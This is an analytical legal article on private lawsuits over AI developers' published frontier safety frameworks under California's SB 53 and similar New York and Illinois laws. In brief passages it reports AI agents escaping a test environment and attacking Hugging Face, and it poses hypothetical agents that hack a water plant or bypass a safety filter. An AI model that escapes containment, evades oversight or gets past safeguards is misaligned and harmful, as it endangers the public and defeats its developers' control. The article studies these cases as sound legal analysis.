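# Private lawsuits based on AI developers' published safety frameworks

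## What do the state frontier AI laws require, and who enforces them?

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a large AI developer explains how it checks its most powerful models for catastrophic dangers and how it handles any it finds. The major developers first published these documents voluntarily, but three US states have since passed laws requiring them: California in 2025, New York in a law finalized in March 2026, and Illinois in July 2026. In each state, the attorney general sues for the main penalties, and none of that money is set aside for people harmed by a model.

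The frameworks are public, though, and private parties have long been able to sue businesses under negligence, consumer protection, securities and corporate law. How far those older laws apply to a developer that departs from its own framework depends partly on what the new statutes require the developer to write and do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the oldest of the three statutes and the model for the others. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

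### Which companies and which risks

SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer below that threshold does not have to publish a safety framework, but it must still publish a short transparency report with each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

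"Catastrophic risk" is the term on which the rest of the statute depends. In the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of the following:

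- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and combinations of software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

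A single death is far below these thresholds, and so is a hack that costs its victim ten million dollars. But the definition concerns risk, so a developer can break a rule in its framework, and thereby violate SB 53, before anyone is harmed. A private plaintiff will often have already suffered an injury, but one much too small to count as a catastrophe. That plaintiff has to explain why a safeguard meant to prevent mass casualties is relevant to the smaller injury.

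### What a framework has to contain

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it conspicuously on its website, implement it and comply with it. The statute lists ten topics the framework must address. These include the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses models against those thresholds, and what mitigations it applies based on the results. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations.

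Three further topics concern security and control: how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The remaining, more administrative topics are how the developer takes account of national, international and industry standards, what internal governance ensures that it follows these processes, and when it will update the document.

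SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach to each of these ten topics. It sets no capability threshold, prescribes no test and lists no acceptable safeguards, and no official has to approve the text. A framework that covered all ten topics in cautious generalities would arguably satisfy the publication duty. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and may change it, but it must publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking its framework therefore needs to know which version applied at the time of the alleged breach.

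The law also requires a large developer to produce a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

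Frontier developers of any size must also report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve an actual injury or a catastrophe that has occurred. The only kind that involves neither is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

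### The four failures that SB 53 penalises

A large frontier developer becomes liable to a civil penalty, a fine that a court imposes outside the criminal law, if it:

1. fails to publish or transmit a required document in compliant form;
2. makes a false or misleading statement of the kind that the statute forbids;
3. fails to report a critical safety incident;
4. fails to comply with its own framework.

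The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest large developers, with revenue just over $500 million, that maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section has no rule for counting violations, so the total penalty for a long-running breach is hard to predict. The section also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the statute but faces no penalty under this section.

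No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If an executive says that the company ran every test in its framework, and sincerely believes it but never checked, the statement would be in good faith but might well not be reasonable, in which case the exception would not apply.

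The fourth failure matters most for private lawsuits because it gives legal force to text that the company wrote itself. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release. SB 53 doesn't require such a test, only that the developer describe how it uses third parties. But once the promise is in the framework, releasing a model without the test violates state law. If the developer had made the same promise in a voluntary policy instead, skipping the test would not have violated SB 53.

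The good-faith exception applies to the ban on misleading statements and does not cover the fourth failure. The California Legislature also did not limit that failure to "material" departures, although it used the word freely elsewhere in the act. Under a literal reading, even a small departure is a violation, and its size affects only the amount of the fine, though a court might read the provision more leniently. The design also gives companies a reason to make fewer specific commitments, because they can be fined for breaking them, while a framework full of phrases such as "where appropriate" is hard to break.

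### How New York and Illinois compare

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version allowed much larger penalties than the amended one. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, published before the amendment, reported maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those figures still circulate but are out of date. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

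Both states took over California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten framework topics nearly word for word. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
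| Penalised failures | The four above | The same four | The same four, plus failure to have an independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording may make a vague framework harder to defend there. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their identity and ownership with this office,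 which can itself fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a similar power to the state's emergency management agency. In both states, then, an agency other than the attorney general has some enforcement power, but enforcement for the four failures remains with the attorney general.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard, since developers deploy the same models across the country. A company is likely to write one framework for all three states. Until the end of 2026, however, departing from that framework can violate only California's law.

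### The attorney general at work

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is formally investigating an attack by AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models. In July 2026 the agents got out of a test environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September and said the office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

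California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws that are much older than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a Civil Code section on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a public right, such as health or safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

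Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, 1/400 of SB 53's maximum. The total would also depend on how many violations a court counted. The suit shows that a frontier developer can be sued under general law over safety failures, and private plaintiffs can use some of that law too.

### Who else can sue

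A private right of action is a statutory right for a private person to sue over a violation of the statute. SB 53 grants one to whistleblowers. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop such an employee from giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or punish them for doing so, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

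The terms of the suit favour the employee. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate and independent reasons. The court can order the developer to stop while the case is pending, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. But the employee can sue only over retaliation or a restriction on reporting, not over the breach of the framework itself, and injured members of the public cannot bring this suit.

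Everyone else has to rely on law outside the three acts, which disclaim any intent to limit existing rights and remedies. A plaintiff also needs standing, which means showing a personal injury or loss before a court will hear the claim. Five routes are available in principle.

In a negligence suit, an injured person seeks damages (money for the harm) and could offer the framework as evidence of the standard of care, the level of caution the law required of the developer in the circumstances. Under the UCL, a person who has lost money or property could argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" business practice and ask for an injunction (an order to act or stop acting) or restitution (the return of what the developer took). A customer who paid for a product because of untrue claims about its safety can sue for false advertising. Investors can sue for securities fraud if a materially false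 statement about the company caused them losses. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers, for example for ignoring the framework they were supposed to oversee.

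## Does enforcement by the attorney general alone block other lawsuits?

Enforcement by the attorney general alone probably does not block other lawsuits in California, although this depends on how a private plaintiff wants to use the framework. Suppose a company loses $10 million when an AI agent breaks into its servers, and the agent's developer had skipped a containment test promised in its framework. The company cannot collect SB 53's penalty, and it almost certainly cannot sue for damages under SB 53 itself. But nothing in the act stops it from suing for negligence and offering the framework as evidence. It is less certain whether the company can use the violation of SB 53 as the legal basis of a claim under another law, such as the UCL.

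### The wording of the enforcement clauses

Under SB 53, the civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". A court could read this to mean that only the attorney general may recover the penalty. A developer would prefer a much broader reading, in which only the attorney general may rely on any part of the act in any lawsuit.

The narrower reading fits the grammar better, because "only" appears in a sentence about the penalty. The California Legislature could have written that only the attorney general may enforce the chapter, but did not.

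New York's clauses come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. The Illinois clauses are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315. The key words differ from California's:

| | Suit for the penalty | Clause on private suits | Clause preserving other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | "brought only by the Attorney General" | None | Section 5(c) of the act |
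| New York | "The attorney general may bring a civil action" | The act does not "establish, authorize or create a private right of action" | Section 1424 |
| Illinois | "brought exclusively by the Attorney General" | The act does not "establish a private right of action" | Section 30 |

New York's penalty clause does not contain "only" or "exclusively", but the state's separate clause on private suits has much of the effect those words would have. New York and Illinois both provide that their acts create no private right of action "associated with violations". Neither state expressly takes away a right to sue under another law, though the suits that remain possible also depend on each state's consumer and negligence law.

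Summaries of these laws can overstate the attorney general's role. Latham & Watkins, for instance, says that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act. The act itself makes only the suit for the civil penalty exclusive to the attorney general.

New York's law also preserves a large developer's ability to argue that another person or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The attorney general can seek a penalty without proving harm, so this defence would matter mostly in suits by injured people. Its inclusion suggests that lawmakers expected some private suits.

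### Can a private plaintiff sue under SB 53 itself?

Courts sometimes infer a private right of action from a statute that does not expressly grant one, but the California Supreme Court has made this difficult. In *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988), a woman injured in a car accident sued the other driver's insurer under a statute against unfair handling of insurance claims. The court overruled its 1979 decision allowing such suits and held that lawmakers had not meant to allow them. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), a card dealer sued his employer under a statute that bars employers from taking workers' tips, and the court again found no private right of action.

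The test in both cases is whether the legislature intended to let private parties sue under the statute. A court looks at the text first, and private parties can sue if it clearly grants them a right to sue or a remedy they can claim. If the text leaves doubt, the court turns to the legislative history. Without adequate evidence of intent, the plaintiff has no claim under the statute.

SB 53 does badly on this test. It lets only the attorney general seek the penalty and offers no remedy to people harmed when a developer breaches its framework. Yet it lets whistleblowers sue. Lawmakers wrote detailed rules for those suits and could have written similar ones for injured members of the public.

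Senator Padilla's California law on companion chatbots, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, requires operators to publish protocols for dealing with self-harm and creates a private right of action for injured parties (Future of Privacy Forum, *Enacted AI Legislation Chart*, 2026). So California was willing to attach a private right of action to a duty to publish AI safety protocols, but it did not create one for frontier AI frameworks.

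A plaintiff could cite the clause requiring courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, but the clause seems too general to outweigh the rest of the text. The law firm Steptoe also concludes that the act creates no private right of action beyond the one for whistleblowers.

A plaintiff who loses on this point can still bring other claims. In both *Moradi-Shalal* and *Lu*, the court barred a suit under a particular statute without making the defendant immune for the underlying conduct. It noted in *Moradi-Shalal* that insurers could still face traditional claims such as fraud, and it suggested in *Lu* that an employee whose tips had been taken might sue for conversion, the wrongful taking of someone's property.

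### What the savings clause preserves

A savings clause keeps other law in force alongside a new statute. SB 53 has a fairly strong one. The act's duties are added to those that other laws impose, and they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York and Illinois use almost identical language.

California's clause is easy to miss because it is in section 5 of the act, which lawmakers did not place in any of the state's codes. The clause is part of the enacted law, but a reader who looks up the SB 53 chapter in the Business and Professions Code will not find it.

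Under the clause, the injured company in the example keeps whatever negligence claim it would have had if SB 53 had never passed. The developer also cannot argue that following its framework relieved it of every other duty. A developer that fully followed its framework could still have been careless, because the framework might have been too weak to protect anyone.

The Legislature's findings, the statements of purpose at the start of the act, fit this reading. Lawmakers wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Due care and foreseeable risk are central to negligence law. The finding is therefore hard to reconcile with an intention to abolish negligence claims, although it does not create a legal duty.

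SB 53 also expressly lists the laws it displaces and those it gives way to. It overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It gives way to federal law that preempts it and to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it. Lawmakers evidently considered how the act should fit with other law, and they did not include private suits in the list. Bonta has not treated SB 53 as the only applicable law either, since his complaint against OpenAI cites older statutes.

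The harder dispute concerns the words "existing law". A negligence suit over a hacked server does not depend on SB 53, so it is plainly an existing remedy. But a UCL claim that a developer acted unlawfully by violating its framework does depend on SB 53, and was not possible before 2026. A developer would argue that the savings clause cannot preserve a claim that did not exist when the act passed. The plaintiff would reply that the UCL is itself existing law and covers unlawful business practices whether the law they violate is old or new. The plaintiff's answer seems better if the UCL normally works this way, which depends on court decisions about borrowing from other statutes.

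### The contrast with the Consumer Privacy Act

California lawmakers have expressly prevented this kind of borrowing before. The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018, gives people rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them. Consumers can sue under the act only over certain data breaches, and section 1798.150(c) bars them from using any part of the act as the basis for a private right of action under any other law.

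Suppose a business fails to give customers a privacy notice that the act requires. If a customer sued under the UCL, relying on that failure as the unlawful practice, section 1798.150(c) would bar the claim. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. Someone who sues a developer for breaking its framework will therefore argue that lawmakers could have copied that bar and chose not to.

A developer could answer that the Consumer Privacy Act needed an explicit limit because it lets consumers sue over some violations and not others, while SB 53 had less need for one because it doesn't let consumers sue. That answer has some force, but SB 53 does let whistleblowers sue, and lawmakers could have added a similar limit there.

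The comparison also exposes a weakness in the plaintiff's case. Section 1798.150(c) also preserves businesses' duties under other law, so a statute can preserve those duties and still forbid private plaintiffs to base claims on a violation of the statute itself. SB 53's savings clause therefore does not, on its own, prove that a plaintiff may use a breach of the act in a UCL suit. The lack of such a prohibition in SB 53 is more useful to the plaintiff than the savings clause.

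### What the history of the bill shows

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. The main account of how enforcement changed between them is *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, less than three weeks before Newsom signed the act.

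SB 1047 would have penalised developers whose models caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first offence would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions, monetary or punitive damages, and attorney's fees.

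Even this tougher bill, SB 1047, relied on public enforcement. The official digest, reproduced by LegiPlex, describes a civil action by the attorney general, and the committee's account of the bill's penalties does not mention lawsuits by injured people. Going by these two summaries, SB 1047 had no general private right of action for SB 53 to drop. Lawmakers did drop a set of heavy public penalties linked to actual harm.

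As SB 53 moved through the Legislature, amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "a much more lenient enforcement mechanism and penalty" than SB 1047's.

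A developer could reasonably argue that private suits over the same violations could undo the compromise lawmakers reached. They negotiated a modest, capped penalty and left it to the attorney general to decide which violations are worth pursuing. If a court ordered a developer to refund $20 to each of a million subscribers, the refunds would total $20 million, 20 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

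But the committee was comparing public penalties. It did not mention private suits in its discussion of enforcement, and neither did the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups in the passages it reproduced from their letter. The groups complained about a $1 million fine for what could be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for enforcement to focus on material failures. They may have thought that the attorney general clause already protected their members from lawsuits by anyone else, or they may not have considered the question.

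Newsom's veto message does not help developers much. He said he objected to SB 1047 because it targeted the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The history is decent evidence that lawmakers wanted small penalties under SB 53, but only weak evidence that they wanted to narrow the older laws.

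Illinois legislators added the clause on private suits by amendment, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. New York's version appeared in a bill introduced in January 2026, about three months after Newsom signed SB 53. Both states thus later added an express clause that SB 53, their model, lacked. That suggests they saw some value in removing doubt, but it is poor evidence of what California lawmakers had intended earlier.

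### How lawyers and policy groups see it

Lily Li, the founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that SB 53's disclosures could lead to consumer suits. Consumers could use the disclosures as evidence of unfair and deceptive trade practices under state or federal law. On this theory, a customer sues under a law that already forbids deception, rather than under SB 53, and compares what the company published with what it did.

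Steptoe is more reserved about the consequences of a violation, listing action by the attorney general and a possible loss of public goodwill. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois act creates no private right of action. Neither statement contradicts Li, since a plaintiff with no claim under a safety statute may still have one under consumer law. But her remark was a brief prediction to a reporter and does not address whether the violation itself could support a claim.

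The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, argued against private enforcement of AI rules on the grounds that private lawyers could sue whether or not anyone had been harmed, and keep the statutory penalties. This is a serious objection to letting private parties collect penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It is much weaker against the suits discussed here, because private parties can't collect SB 53's penalties and a negligence plaintiff has to prove an actual injury.

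## Can a published framework set the standard of care in a negligence case?

A published framework can help a jury decide how careful a developer should have been, but it probably will not settle the question alone. The test in negligence is whether the defendant acted as a reasonably careful person would have in the same circumstances. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongfully injuring someone) that clearly applies to AI developers today. Defective products are subject to stricter rules, but most states have not decided whether software counts as a product.

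An injured person could present a developer's framework as evidence of industry custom, as the developer's own safety rule, as the basis for a violation of SB 53, or as a promise to protect others. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to install a filter on any model capable of serious cyberattacks before releasing it. The filter would stop the model from tampering with industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories and utilities. To meet a launch date, the developer releases a model in California without the filter. An unsupervised AI agent running on the model breaks into the controls of a water treatment plant and releases chlorine gas, which badly hurts one worker.

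The worker first has to show that the developer was careless. She also has to prove that it owed her a duty and that the missing filter caused her injury.

### What other developers do

A jury may consider what others in the same business usually do. If several other developers promise a similar filter in their frameworks, the worker can argue that such filters are normal practice and that this developer fell short. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. SB 53 makes the comparison easier because every large developer has to publish a framework on the same ten topics.

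A framework is only indirect evidence of custom, though. It shows what a developer promised, and the worker would need testimony or records to show that the other developers installed their filters. There are also very few large frontier developers, so if two have the filter and three do not, the custom is hard to identify.

In any event, industry custom does not decide the case. The leading authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court decision about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Only one tugboat company routinely supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held that the tugs should have had them, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

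A developer therefore cannot excuse a missing filter by showing that its competitors have none either. But developers can also use the principle to argue that a common precaution goes beyond what reasonable care requires.

When custom does not settle the standard of care, courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant who did not take a precaution is negligent if B < PL. B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the probability of harm, P is the size of that reduction.

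Ramakrishnan gives an example, intended to compare liability rules, that also works as an illustration of this formula. A catastrophe would cause $200 billion in damage. A developer can choose between three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk of catastrophe | Extra cost over the previous option | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | – | – |
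| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step prevents far more expected harm than it costs, so under Hand's formula a developer that stopped at the basic programme would be negligent. Real juries will rarely have such neat numbers, but a framework and the risk assessments made under it may be the best evidence of how dangerous the developer thought its model was and which precautions it considered practical.

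Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures could impose extra penalties on a developer that causes a catastrophe after leaving out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used. SB 53 has no such penalty, but a jury could treat a single competitor's filter as proof that the precaution was available, much as Hand treated the one company's radios.

### The developer's own rules

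In California, the worker can offer the developer's own framework, not just other companies' frameworks, as evidence of what reasonable care required.

The leading case is *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a collision between a car and a police car answering an emergency call. The plaintiffs offered police training bulletins on emergency driving as evidence, but the trial judge excluded them. The California Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because an organisation's safety rules reflect its informed judgment about which precautions it can take without unduly hampering its work, and a jury can learn from them.

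This reasoning applies well to the missing filter. The developer knows its model better than any outsider does, and it decided in advance that the filter was necessary and feasible, so it would struggle to persuade a jury that the filter was pointless or impossible to build.

But under *Dillenbeck*, a safety rule is only evidence of the standard of care, and breaking one is not automatically negligent. The developer could argue that it had promised more than reasonable care required, or that later tests had convinced it that another safeguard worked better. Its defense will be easier if the framework promised only "appropriate protections against cyber misuse". If the developer adds a stricter rule after the accident, section 1151 of California's Evidence Code generally prevents the plaintiff from using that change to prove negligence.

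Some states are less willing to admit internal rules. Virginia's highest court held in *Virginia Railway & Power v. Godsey* (1915) that a company's private rules do not determine its duty to others, and excluded them as evidence. New York courts do not accept the breach of an internal rule as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. The concern is that admitting these rules punishes companies for setting themselves high standards, because a company with no rules would not face this evidence.

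This concern has some merit. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which is especially worrying because society relies so heavily on them to discover those risks. SB 53 reduces the problem for frameworks because it requires large developers to have one, so they cannot protect themselves by going without. A developer can still write a vaguer framework, and excluding frameworks from trials would remove one reason to do so. But exclusion would also prevent juries from seeing some of the best evidence of what the developer knew.

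Plaintiffs already cite departures from internal safety plans in suits against AI developers. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. The suit predates SB 53, so it does not depend on the act. A published framework would make such allegations easier to write because plaintiffs could compare the company's conduct with a public document.

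### Breaking SB 53 as proof of negligence

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute counts as negligence or raises a presumption of it. California uses a presumption. Section 669 of the Evidence Code has four elements:

1. the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
2. the violation caused death or injury to a person or property;
3. the injury resulted from the kind of occurrence that the statute was designed to prevent;
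4. the injured person belonged to the class of people that the statute was meant to protect.

If the worker establishes all four, the jury has to presume that the developer was careless unless the developer proves that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to obey the law might have done. The worker is considerably better off than under *Dillenbeck*, where the worker still has to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have installed the filter.

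The violation itself should be fairly easy to prove, because a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks SB 53. The worker's case would be weaker if the framework let the developer decide when to use the filter.

The main obstacle is that the harm must be the kind the rule was meant to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the sheep's owner lost his claim because lawmakers had required pens to stop the spread of disease.

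The developer would argue that lawmakers wrote SB 53 to prevent mass disasters, and that an injury to one worker, however serious, is not a mass disaster.

The worker can reasonably answer that she was hurt by the kind of event lawmakers feared, though it had fewer victims. Section 669 refers to the nature of the occurrence and does not mention its size. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised cyberattacks, including the one on the water plant. If the wind had carried the gas into a nearby town, the same attack might have injured hundreds of people.

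She could also point to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Injury to one person is enough, so lawmakers did not ignore smaller accidents. The developer could answer that this definition matters mainly for reporting, and that officials may want to hear about small accidents as warnings of larger ones, which would be consistent with an act aimed only at catastrophes.

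No controlling decision resolves this dispute. The worker's argument seems reasonable but far from certain, and it depends heavily on how closely her injury resembles the disasters in the statute. The same argument would almost certainly fail for someone who took a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice, even if the developer had broken its framework, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes nothing similar.

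The protected class is a smaller problem. A catastrophe could hurt anyone, so the act seems to protect the general public, including people who work at water plants. The developer might object that lawmakers meant to protect the public as a whole, not its individual members.

In California, judges usually decide as a matter of law whether the violated law was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. The worker could therefore lose the presumption before a jury hears the case. Even then, she could still use the framework under *Dillenbeck*.

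Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes further, describing the act's catastrophic risk standard as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". This overstates the statute, which does not impose a general duty to keep catastrophic risk below some level. A court would have to take that step itself, through section 669 or ordinary negligence.

### A public promise to protect others

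The worker could also argue that the developer took on a duty by promising the filter. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law that California courts follow on this point, covers a person who undertakes to provide services to someone else that are necessary to protect a third party. That person must use reasonable care and can be liable for physical harm if one of the following is true:

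- the lack of care increased the risk of harm;
- the person had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the third party;
- the harm occurred because someone relied on the undertaking.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule to a promised safeguard in *Paz v. State of California* (2000). Property developers had agreed to install traffic signals at a dangerous intersection but had not finished when a motorcyclist was injured there. They were not liable because their delay had not made the intersection more dangerous.

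The AI developer is in a weaker position because it created the danger by releasing the model. It might argue that the release should be compared with releasing the same model without promising a filter, in which case the broken promise added no risk. A court could more naturally compare the release with what the framework required, which was to withhold the model until the filter was ready.

Reliance is harder for the worker to prove if she had never heard of the framework. But section 324A also covers reliance by the person to whom the defendant provided the service. If the water company let the agent work on its network and left out its own protections because the developer had promised the filter in its framework, the worker would have a much better claim.

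The worker faces two more difficulties. Section 324A is about services for someone else, and a developer that tests and filters its own model could argue that it is only running its own business. Courts have not fully settled whether a promise counts as an undertaking if the defendant never began to carry it out. The worker would have a stronger case if the developer had started building the filter and then abandoned it.

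This theory will often add little, because a company that creates a risk of physical injury normally owes a duty of care whether or not it has promised anything. An undertaking could matter more when a third party deliberately misuses a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected manufacturers, including gun makers, from liability for foreseeable misuse of their products. A promise to guard against a specific misuse would give the plaintiff grounds to argue that the court should treat the AI developer differently.

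### When the developer followed its framework

Now suppose the developer installed the filter as promised, but the agent bypassed it. The developer would offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. That evidence could be quite persuasive, especially if outside experts had tested the filter before release and the developer had acted on their findings.

Complying with a published framework would not conclusively show that a developer met the standard of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat compliance with regulatory requirements as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. SB 53's savings clause supports the same conclusion, since the act's duties add to those under other law.

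California courts sometimes accept compliance with legal requirements as enough to meet the standard of care. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child became seriously ill after his mother, who could read only Spanish, gave him aspirin with an English-language warning. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to add a Spanish warning, because regulators and lawmakers had considered when to require foreign-language labels and required only English for this kind of medicine.

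A developer could not easily use *Ramirez* to defend its framework. No regulator or legislature has considered whether its filter is good enough, since SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. A developer that promises little can easily keep its promises, so complying with a framework is usually weaker evidence of care than breaching it is of carelessness. The defence is also weaker if the developer discovered a weakness in its safeguards after writing the framework. If its own tests showed that agents could get around the filter one time in five, a careful company would have done more than the framework required.

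There is still a good reason to give compliance some weight. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. If the developer had to pay regardless of fault, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it would have no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, taking more care could save the developer, because a jury might find that it had not been careless. In-house lawyers can use this argument to press for better testing and safeguards.

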